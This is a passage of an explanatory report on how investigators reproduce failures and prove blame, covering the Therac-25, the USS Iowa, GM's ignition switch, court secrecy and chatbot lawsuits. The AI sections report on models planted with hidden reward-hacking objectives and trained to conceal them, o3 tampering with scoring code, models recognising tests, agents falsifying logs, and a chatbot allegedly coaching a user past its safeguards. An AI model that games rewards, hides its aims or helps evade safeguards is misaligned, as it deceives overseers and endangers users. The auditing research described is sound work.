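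After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL did investigate. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. They wired in the suspected fault, found some real weaknesses and corrected them. AECL then claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, although it told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. Simulating a suspected fault shows what that fault would do, but not whether it caused the accident.

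The claim misled staff at the next hospital. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a burn in parallel stripes. The hospital's physicist, quoted by Leveson and Turner, later wrote that with such an improvement in safety, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. AECL wrote to the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have produced the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

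### Reproducing Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she needed "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the machine had verified the settings and was ready. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received 6 of 202 units of radiation. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused.

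The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second dose hit him. The operator did not know, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later.

The operator had made a typing mistake, dismissed a warning and treated the patient without working monitors, and an inquiry could have used these facts to blame her. But the machine's documentation did not explain the warning. A sheet attached to the machine called it a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. Harmless stops were also routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 apparent underdoses on some days.

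Two AECL engineers spent a day trying to reproduce Malfunction 54 and failed. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. That patient died within three weeks.

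This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the sequence with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After many attempts they produced Malfunction 54. The overdose occurred only if someone edited the prescription quickly, as a person does after typing hundreds of them, and Hager had to practise before he could cause it at will.

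He then measured the dose at about 804 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but the beam had overwhelmed his instrument. After adjusting it, he put the dose above 4,000 rads, whereas the first Tyler patient had been prescribed 180.

AECL called the next day to say it could not reproduce the error. Hager explained how fast to type. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads. That ruled out a fault peculiar to the Tyler machine or its operator. AECL had denied for ten months that an overdose was possible. On 2 May, three weeks after the second Tyler accident, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective.

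### The software faults and why tests missed them

The fault at Tyler arose because two parts of the program acted on different versions of the same prescription:

1. The operator typed "x" and moved on. The program began setting up the beam for X-rays.
2. Setting the magnets that steer the beam took about eight seconds, which the program divided into several short waits.
3. The program checked for changes to the prescription only during the first wait, because it then cleared the marker that told it to keep checking.
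4. If the operator changed "x" to "e" during a later wait, the program missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. A separate part of the program did read the corrected letter, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The program never compared the beam with the turntable, and the screen showed the corrected prescription.
7. The powerful beam overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so they registered too little radiation.

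Operators became more likely to trigger this failure as they grew more skilled and typed faster, so a careful engineer who typed slowly would never have seen it. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that he meant hours of use. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors.

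Outsiders could also fail to find the fault. The Therac-20 contained the same error, but its separate circuits kept the beam off. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago centre, could not reproduce it on his Therac-20 at first. Two months later he realised that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived, and he traced this to the unusual ways they edited the settings.

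The machine was still unsafe after one fault had been reproduced. In January 1987 the Yakima machine gave another patient a fatal overdose. AECL again could not reproduce the error at first, according to the teaching account *Anders Engman*. AECL's engineer and the hospital's physicist eventually found a different flaw. During set-up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. As Leveson and Turner explain, the counter could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed "set" at that moment could fire the full beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

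If testers had pressed "set" at random moments, each attempt would have had a 1 in 256 chance of exposing the flaw. Fifty attempts would have had about an 18% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would have required 766 attempts. Edward Miller of the FDA concluded that testing was unlikely to catch every error that depended on such precise timing, so designers had to keep those errors from causing a catastrophe. AECL eventually added hardware that shut off a dangerous beam after a single pulse.

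After the second Yakima accident, hospital staff also re-examined the woman with the striped burn from the first and concluded that she had received an overdose after all. Miller thought the same counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident, which AECL had attributed to a switch. Nobody could prove it, but Leveson and Turner treat the Hamilton investigation as a warning against settling on a cause without adequate evidence.

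### The explosion on the USS *Iowa*

On 19 April 1989, five bags of propellant exploded in the open breech of a 16-inch gun on the American battleship *Iowa*, killing 47 sailors. In September the Navy announced that Clayton Hartwig, who had been in charge of the gun and died in the explosion, had most probably placed a detonating device between the bags. Its case included a psychological analysis by the FBI and traces of foreign material on the shell in the gun. Suspicion of him had begun with his life insurance policy, which named a shipmate as beneficiary. As the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy* points out, Hartwig had taken out the policy more than two years earlier.

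The Navy's case also depended on its tests of possible accidental causes. It had ruled out all of these causes and concluded that someone must have acted deliberately. One possible accident was an *overram*, in which the mechanical rammer pushes the bags too far and drives them against the shell. The Navy had tested overramming using bags of wooden pellets with powder at each end, so these tests could not have revealed an explosion that started when real propellant pellets broke.

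The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, asked Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, to review the Navy's work. Sandia dropped real powder bags to simulate an overram. In the 18th test, on 24 May 1990, the powder exploded and destroyed the apparatus. Sandia presented its findings to a Senate committee the next day, and the Navy stopped firing its 16-inch guns. The Los Angeles Times reported in *GAO's Report to Senate Fails to Back Iowa Blast Theory* that Senator Sam Nunn said the GAO's finding would "essentially eviscerate" the Navy's conclusion.

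Most of the pellets in a bag stood upright in layers, but the Navy laid a small, variable number on their sides in a "trim layer" at one end to bring each bag to the correct weight. A fast overram could crack the pellets in the trim layer and throw hot fragments into the black powder at the base of the next bag. The Navy's full-scale tests confirmed that this could happen.

GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991) contains Sandia's final estimate of the risk. Bags with between one and about 12 trim pellets were the most sensitive. The probability that five randomly chosen bags from the ship's supply would include one in a dangerous position was 0.166. If they did, the probability that an overram at 14 feet per second would ignite them was about 0.087. Multiplying the two gives:

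0.166 × 0.087 ≈ 0.0144, or about 1 in 70

Sandia calculated that statistical uncertainty could raise this to about 1 in 16. On the central estimate, 50 high-speed overrams with randomly chosen bags would have had a 48% chance of producing no explosion. The tests were informative because the engineers chose the most sensitive arrangements.

These probabilities assume that a high-speed overram occurred. GAO's *Battleships* (1991) reports that crews normally rammed powder at 1 to 2 feet per second and the shell at 14. Sandia found clear evidence that the rammer had gone too far, but could not establish how fast it was moving or why. It called a high-speed overram a possible cause and said that the full explanation might never be known.

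Sandia's examination of the physical evidence weakened the case against Hartwig more than its explosion tests did. The Navy had interpreted steel wool fibres, calcium, chlorine and glycols as the remains of a detonator. Sandia looked for the same materials where no detonator could have left them. It found similar fibres, calcium and chlorine on the shells from the two neighbouring guns, whose breeches had been closed. Investigators had lost track of those shells until November 1990. Sandia also found the fibres in grooves on the centre gun's shell that had been sealed off from the blast. The glycols were ingredients of a fluid that crews used to maintain the guns and that the Navy had poured in to free the stuck shell. Sandia concluded that there was no explicit physical evidence of a detonator.

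The Navy's second inquiry again found no plausible accidental cause, partly because the tests seemed to require an overram of 24 inches and the Navy had measured 21. Sandia measured the rammer about 5.5 inches further in than the Navy had, which would answer that objection if Sandia was right. On 17 October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the Navy, withdrew the accusation against Hartwig, saying there was no "clear and convincing proof", and expressed regret to his family. He still maintained that nobody had established a plausible accidental cause. By then the Navy had redesigned the powder bags to remove the trim layer, but it had not acknowledged that the original design had caused the explosion.

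Sandia's work was enough to clear Hartwig, because the Navy's argument required every accidental cause to be impossible and Sandia had shown that one was realistic. The work did not prove that an overram caused the explosion. That would have required evidence about the rammer's speed, and the explosion had destroyed too much of it.

### Rerunning an AI system

An AI model is in some ways much easier to test than a gun or a radiation machine. When clinics reproduced the Tyler fault, the doses varied enormously from one Therac-25 to another, but copies of a trained model are identical. An investigator with a saved conversation can give the model the same text 1,000 times, change a single sentence, or restart the exchange just before it went wrong, without endangering anyone.

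Failures are also harder to reproduce because a model's answers vary from run to run, and a saved conversation may leave out the system prompt and memories of earlier chats. An agent's surroundings change as websites are updated and other agents come and go. Even the logs may be wrong, as they were when agents falsified records during the Hugging Face attack.

After reproducing the failure, investigators still have to explain it. Hager's discovery led engineers to specific instructions in a program, but a model's weights are harder to read. *Interpretability* researchers try to identify patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas.

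Most outsiders can put questions to a chatbot but cannot inspect the model or its training data. Therac-25 users were in a similar position in March 1987, when they asked AECL for the source code and it refused. They could still test the machines in their own hospitals.

### Finding an objective that researchers had planted

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could discover a model's objective without being told what it was. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first had to create a model with a known defect in its objective. They chose an exaggerated form of reward hacking, in which the model tries to get high scores from the *reward model*, the software that rates its answers during training, even when the result is worse for the user.

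To plant the objective, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective when asked. The model also exploited biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. It had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, as well as a list of odd habits.

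Four teams who did not know how the researchers had trained the model then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three identified the objective. Between them, they questioned the model in unusual ways, looked for revealing patterns in its internal activity, and searched the training documents for the source of its strange behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer does, and did not find the objective.

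The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to measure how much. The fourth team lacked both the training data and the model's internals, so the comparison does not show how much each would have helped. Questioning alone may not always fail. In later work the researchers found that the model could reveal its secret when they had it write the user's side of a conversation, because they had trained only the assistant's side to conceal it.

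AI agents can now do some of this auditing, though not reliably. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an automated investigator, which found the underlying objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many separate investigations raised the figure to 42%. A developer that ran a single investigation and found nothing would therefore learn very little.

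*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. Its automated investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts, and gained less from tools that examined the model's internals. This seems to conflict with the four teams' experience, but an automated investigator may be worse than a human expert at interpreting such evidence. *AuditBench* also found that a tool could work well by itself and still not help the investigator.

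### Planted objectives and natural ones

These experiments may make auditing look easier than it is. The teams expected to find something wrong, whereas an investigator looking into a complaint may not know whether the model has a defect. The training data also contained documents that came close to stating the planted objective. A natural defect would be more likely to emerge from thousands of small rewards, none of which describes it. *AuditBench* supports this concern, because its models were easier to audit when researchers had planted the behaviour through written descriptions rather than examples.

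However, the researchers had deliberately trained their models to keep the secret. A natural defect may be easier to see if training hasn't encouraged the model to hide it, as with the flattery in GPT-4o.

Outsiders have repeatedly reproduced at least one natural behaviour that resembles an objective defect. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of research engineering tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

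METR could count the cheating but could not retrain o3 with different rewards to see whether the cheating stopped. Its evidence therefore fits a defect in the model's objective but doesn't prove that training caused it. The evidence also came from tests in which nobody had blamed a user. A user who had been blamed would have equivalent evidence if the harmful answer kept appearing in many reruns of the disputed conversation and in response to similar ordinary requests.

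### Models that recognise a test

Engineers who tested the Therac-25 missed the fault because they typed too slowly. The machine could not tell engineers from operators, but an AI model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaves better during tests, a valid complaint about it could look unfounded.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored how well each model told the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but Anthropic found some evidence that it can. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report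 on the model's abilities and risks, the company reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, harmful behaviour increased in some tests.

Suppressing those patterns is one way to avoid the problem, but it requires access to the model's internals and may disturb other behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. A simpler method is to replay real conversations instead of inventing scenarios, which suits a disputed case particularly well because the investigator already has a real exchange.

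### Models that are no longer available

None of these methods works if the model is no longer available. By the time the Yakima hospital recognised its first patient's burn as abnormal, staff had thrown away the slotted trays that might have explained the stripes, and nobody could recreate the arrangement. A developer who replaces a model can remove similar evidence for thousands of users at once. The newer version may behave differently, so failing to reproduce a complaint on it is weak evidence about the old one.

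Developers can store a model much more easily than a hospital can keep an old radiation machine. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. But keeping the weights does not give outsiders the right to run them. OpenAI's research model from the Hugging Face attack was unavailable to the investigators only weeks later.

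A faithful rerun would also need the hidden instructions, stored memories, tools and settings in use at the time of the failure. A user can save the conversation and note the date and the model's name, but only the developer can save the rest. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 cover incidents during training or testing, but a developer that has classed a complaint as misuse may never preserve this material.

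## Court-ordered disclosure of company records

A lawsuit can force a company to preserve its internal records and hand them over during *discovery*, the stage in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and give sworn testimony. American courts allow broader discovery than most, which is one reason so many hidden defects have been revealed there.

### From complaint to trial

Suppose the family of the patient who died sues the maker of the infusion pump, and the maker blames the nurse. In a US federal court, the case would normally go through these steps:

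1. The family files a complaint, which says what happened and which legal claims follow from it. The maker can ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then generally assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so a case that survives this stage has proved nothing about the keypad.
2. The family sends document requests, perhaps for keypad tests and complaints from other hospitals. The maker usually has 30 days to respond. It can object that a request is irrelevant, costs too much for what is at stake, or covers confidential legal advice. The family can then ask the judge for an order, and the judge can penalise a maker that disobeys it.
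3. The family's lawyers take depositions, in which the maker's employees answer questions under oath before any trial. Each normally lasts no more than one day of seven hours.
4. The family's expert inspects the pump, and may test it or take it apart.
5. The judge often issues a protective order, which lets the maker mark documents as confidential. The family's lawyers and experts can use those documents in the case but can't show them to outsiders.
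6. The parties settle, or a judge or jury decides the case.

The family's request also has to match how the company labels its records. If the maker filed other hospitals' complaints under "user entry error", a request for "reports of keypad faults" might produce nothing. In a deposition, the family's lawyers can ask the employee who handles complaints how the company sorts them.

### The ignition switch in Brooke Melton's car

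In March 2010 Brooke Melton, 29, was fatally injured when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt skidded into another vehicle on a Georgia highway. The first explanation was that she had lost control on a rainy night, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Why Civil Litigation Matters to Safety*, which relies heavily on the family's lawyer, Lance Cooper. Her parents went to Cooper after the other driver made a legal claim against them.

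The Cobalt's ignition switch turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or the weight of a key ring could move it from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine, the power steering and the power brakes, and disabled the airbags. On a wet road, the effects of suddenly heavy steering can look very much like driver error.

Cooper sued the manufacturer, General Motors (GM). After 18 months of document requests and a court order, he obtained records showing that GM engineers had found the problem in 2004, before the 2005 Cobalt went on sale. GM sold the cars without fixing the switch. It sent dealers a bulletin about the problem in October 2005 and offered customers a key cover that replaced the slot in the key with a small hole.

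The records contained no explanation for why the accidents were concentrated in Cobalts from before the 2008 model year, even though the switch had the same part number in every year. GM's investigators could not explain this either. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, testified in a deposition that he had not ordered any change to it.

Cooper's expert X-rayed switches from two model years and found that they were different, which GM's outside lawyers called a "bombshell" (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). DeGiorgio had approved a stiffer switch in 2006 and kept the old part number. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate the delay, told the Senate that GM staff understood the change only after this comparison in 2013, and that GM then took another ten months to recall the cars (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

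GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million in 2013 and announced the recall in February 2014. Papers sent to Congress included documents showing that DeGiorgio had asked the supplier to modify the switch. ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue, says plaintiff's lawyer* reports that these documents led to the Melton case being reopened, which GM settled a second time on undisclosed terms. Discovery had therefore exposed the defect without producing one of the most important documents about it.

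The federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had held much of the evidence for years. In 2007 its contractor examined a fatal Cobalt crash in which the airbags had not opened. The car's data recorder showed that the ignition switch had been in "accessory", and the contractor cited GM's bulletin and found at least six similar complaints. But it treated the question of whether the car's wiring let the airbags work in that position as outside its task. Nobody with the power to order a recall followed up on the evidence.

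### Incompetence or cover-up

Valukas interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. He blamed a long series of individual and organisational failures. GM engineers knew that the cars could stall while moving but did not treat this as a safety problem. Those who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that it also disabled the airbags. They then argued over whether a repair was worth its cost.

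Cooper disagreed. "It wasn't incompetence. It was a cover-up," he told reporters, citing documents from discovery. In its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, also complained that Valukas's report left out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect, and that the report amounted to a defence against criminal charges.

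Federal prosecutors later supported part of the cover-up claim. In September 2015, GM admitted failing to disclose a deadly defect to NHTSA and consumers, and agreed to forfeit $900 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The government charged GM with a scheme to conceal facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud, but deferred the prosecution for three years. GM failed to disclose the defect from spring 2012 to February 2014, according to the department's *United States v. General Motors*.

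Both accounts are consistent with those dates. GM's admission covers the last two years, when its staff had a good idea of what was wrong. It does not establish whether engineers hid a danger or misunderstood it during the decade before. Even Valukas's account includes one act of concealment, as he found that the engineer who changed the switch had denied doing so to GM's safety investigators.

GM's acceptance of the defect mattered more to a blamed driver. But Valukas had left it to courts and others to decide which accidents the switch had caused, so each driver still needed evidence about their own crash. Candice Anderson's fiancé died in 2004 when her Saturn Ion, another GM model with the switch, ran off a Texas road, and she pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide. A judge cleared her in November 2014, after GM linked the crash to the defect.

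### How evidence stays secret

Most of what a company hands over never reaches the public. *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014), an Associated Press report in the Toledo Blade, drew on the version of DeGiorgio's deposition that a House subcommittee had released. The Meltons' lawyers had also released the deposition, but with his words blacked out.

Two kinds of court order keep evidence secret. A protective order covers material that the parties exchange privately, and a judge can grant one for "good cause". A sealing order covers material filed with the court, such as an engineer's memo attached to a motion. The public has a right to see court records, so most federal appeals courts require a much stronger reason for sealing them. The judge is supposed to consider each document and explain the decision, even when neither side objects to sealing.

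Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, tested whether federal judges follow those rules, using records from more than two million civil cases. They found that judges granted at least 90% of requests to seal. A high success rate could mean that lawyers ask only when they have a good reason, so they also read over 600 orders. Half cited no legal standard, and most of the rest cited the weaker one for protective orders. In about three-quarters of the requests, the other side neither opposed sealing nor openly supported it, so nobody argued for disclosure.

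The same study opens with a case in which secrecy protected the explanation that the operator was at fault. In October 2000, on a hunting trip in Montana, Barb Barber was lifting the safety catch to unload her Remington Model 700 rifle when it fired and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus. People repeatedly asked whether she had touched the trigger, and she said her finger had been nowhere near it.

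Twelve years earlier, in a town 85 miles away, another Model 700 had gone off in a 13-year-old's hands and shot his brother in both legs. That family had sued, and the court file included evidence that Remington knew about the defect, but a federal court had sealed the file. The Barbers didn't know about the case, so they couldn't use it to answer the question about the trigger. In 2012 a judge partly granted their request to open the file.

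Reuters tried to measure how often this happens in a 2019 investigation called "Hidden Injustice". Two of its reporters, Levine and Girion (2019), in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News*, described the results to Congress. With two colleagues, they had read the court dockets of 115 of the largest groups of product liability cases from the previous 20 years, covering nearly 250,000 lawsuits. Claims Journal, which reprinted a Reuters article, gives the main result:

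- In 55 of the 115 groups (48%), judges had allowed evidence relevant to public health or safety to be filed under seal.
- In 85% of those 55, or about 47, the judges had given no explanation.
- In 45 groups, protective orders were broad enough for the parties to mark almost any document confidential, as Claims Journal reports from a later article in the series.

The reporters had to infer the contents of the sealed documents from unredacted passages and other public filings, and they counted a group only when the connection to safety was clear, so the true number could be higher than 55. But these were the largest cases, with the most documents and the best-funded lawyers, so 48% is not a good estimate for ordinary lawsuits.

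Levine and Girion also said that judges had been sealing evidence about a Remington rifle trigger since the early 1980s, and that nearly 200 people had died in shootings blamed on it by the time a Missouri judge refused to keep the records secret in 2014. Remington had known of the problem since the late 1940s. The company's 2014 recall was for a newer trigger with a different fault, not for the older rifles, as Levine and Girion stated. Under a class-action settlement, Remington offered owners of the older rifles new triggers but denied that the old design was defective.

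Settlements prolong the secrecy. Evidence in court files would often become public at trial, but Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) reports that nearly all product liability cases end before then. A family may have good reasons to settle, since a trial takes years and they might lose, and their lawyers have a duty to them, not to future buyers. Levine and Girion report that plaintiffs' lawyers avoid fighting over secrecy because it would take time and cost their clients money.

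An expert who sees the evidence may also have to keep it confidential. David Egilman, a medical expert in a lawsuit over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, gave internal documents from its maker, Eli Lilly, to *The New York Times*. Eli Lilly threatened to seek criminal sanctions, and Egilman paid the company $100,000 in 2007. About a year later, Eli Lilly agreed to plead guilty and pay $1.4 billion.

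Disclosure can show that blaming users was a deliberate policy. In 2001, as reports of addiction to the painkiller OxyContin grew, Richard Sackler of Purdue Pharma, which made the drug, wrote in an email that the company had to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible". The email became public in 2019 through a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts.

### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

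On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot controlling the steering. He dropped his phone and bent to pick it up. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

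McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible, because he was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs accepted that he was at fault but argued that Tesla was too, because it had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had led them to trust the system too much.

To test these arguments, both sides needed to know what the car had detected. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find the package. In 2024 an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered traces from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received it, and Tesla then found the file on its servers. Tesla's lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything on purpose.

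In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the damages came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for $60 million, which would have ended the case before the jury heard about the missing data.

The verdict is not final. Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reported in September that the plaintiffs were asking a federal appeals court to uphold it. On 9 November Tesla urged the court to throw it out, still arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The jury's finding concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings about it, and did not require anyone to establish what training had taught the software to pursue.

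Experts made the decisive discoveries about both the Cobalt and the Tesla by examining an object the maker no longer controlled. A chatbot user has no such object because the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer also keeps the logs of what its safety systems detected.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old discussed earlier, died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 26 August. They claimed that GPT-4o's design was defective because OpenAI had built it to keep people engaged through constant agreement and humanlike empathy, and had not made it end conversations about self-harm. They also alleged that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but nothing stopped the conversations, and that the company had shortened its safety testing to release the model before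 a rival's.

OpenAI answered in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Its main defences were:

- Adam had misused the service. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and prohibited users from getting round its safeguards.
- ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and he had been at risk for years before he used it.
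- Users had agreed that they relied on its answers at their own risk.
- Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, barred the claims.

Several of these points depend on records that only discovery can supply. The parties disagree about how Adam got past the safeguards. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him how to phrase his requests, and if so, it would be strange to call the result his misuse. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals, but that count doesn't cover what ChatGPT told him in the rest of the conversations. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. That is a better reason for secrecy than most, but it prevents outsiders from checking either side's account.

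The misuse defence also depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, which makes the use hard to call unforeseeable. However, OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam died, and a court would want to know what the company had measured when it designed and released GPT-4o. The Raines could ask for earlier counts and any discussion of them before the launch.

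Defendants can also use discovery against families. In October 2025 OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for a list of everyone who had attended Adam's memorial service, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. A defendant is entitled to look for other causes of a death, but some families will drop a claim rather than answer such requests.

By the start of December 2026, no public report had described a verdict in the case. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* noted in October that the wrongful-death allegations against OpenAI had yet to undergo legal scrutiny and did not by themselves establish the company's liability.

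### The cases that followed

California's courts have coordinated many of the ChatGPT lawsuits into a single proceeding, No. 5431. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the campaign group Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to join the proceeding.

Coordinating lawsuits lets one judge handle disputes over evidence and many plaintiffs share the same documents and depositions. Their lawyers can also compare what different people asked the same version of a model and what it replied, which a single family cannot do. But a broad protective order would restrict that comparison to the lawyers and their experts, as happened in many of the cases Reuters counted.

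The same events can lead to cases in more than one court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit as a duplicate. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death, but reasoned that a model that encouraged delusions might have caused one and not the other.

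A settlement can stop the process, as happened in an earlier lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, and Google in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the app's design proceed, treating the app as a product for those claims. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, months before the planned trial, so no jury considered the design.

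### What company records could prove about an objective

No court in these lawsuits has yet found that training gave a model a harmful objective. OpenAI published its explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy voluntarily, before the Raines sued. Future disclosure could provide much better evidence, though each kind of record would leave some questions unanswered.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
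|---|---|---|
| Reward specifications | What the developer chose to reward, and how heavily | Whether the model learned something else that also scored well |
| Preference data (people's ratings of answers) | Whether raters favoured flattery or false reassurance | How far the model extended that pattern to new situations |
| Internal tests | What the model did before release, and what the company knew | How it behaved in situations nobody tested |
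| Launch decisions | Who received a warning and why they went ahead | Why the model behaved as it did |
| Conversation logs | How often the harm occurred, with which users and versions | Whether training, instructions or something else caused it |
| Saved models | Whether the behaviour recurs, and when in training it appeared | Which reward caused it, unless someone retrains the model without that reward |

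In the case of the airline's refund assistant, an email in which a manager writes "customers rate it higher when it says the refund is done" would show that the developer knew about the incentive. A jury might reasonably find the developer negligent on that evidence. But the documents alone would not rule out that the assistant made its false promises because it misread the database.

The Cobalt switch also differed from its specification, which required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn it. Early switches needed only 4 to 10. An expert who read only the specification would have concluded that the switch was fine. A reward specification likewise describes what the developer wanted, and the trained model may differ from it.

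AI developers often update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, much as GM changed a part without changing its number. A lawyer who requests the test results "for GPT-4o" might therefore receive results for a version the user never used. A safer request would cover every version in service between two dates and the change in training that produced each one.

A company may also have no records of a defect in a model's objective because nobody who built the model noticed it. A search of the company's email would then find no warning. The absence of any test may be useful evidence for a negligence claim, but it doesn't help to show what the model had learned.

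Under American product liability law, a claimant does not have to prove what the model's objective was. The family's lawyers therefore have little reason to pay for an experiment that would identify it, and the judge may consider a request for one irrelevant.

### Access to the model itself

Courts already let experts inspect valuable software on a secured computer under the owner's rules. A judge could let an expert run a saved model the same way, so the expert would not need to take a copy away. This would mostly address a developer's worry that a rival might steal the weights. Such access is also becoming more necessary, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and customers can no longer test it there.

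At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, replaying a 20,000-token conversation 1,000 times would cost about $200. Retraining a large model without one reward could cost millions, and the developer would probably persuade a judge that this was out of proportion to a single claim. Dozens of families in a coordinated proceeding would have a stronger case for expensive tests. As a cheaper compromise, the expert could compare checkpoints from before and after the developer introduced the reward, though the developer may have made other changes in between.

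A copyright case shows that courts will order disclosure on a large scale. In November 2025, in a suit by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the dispute, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A harmful answer that occurs once in every 100,000 conversations would appear about 200 times in a sample that large. Users outside the lawsuit have a fair complaint about their privacy, and a judge in a case about suicide would have to take it seriously.

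### People who cannot sue, and the states that can

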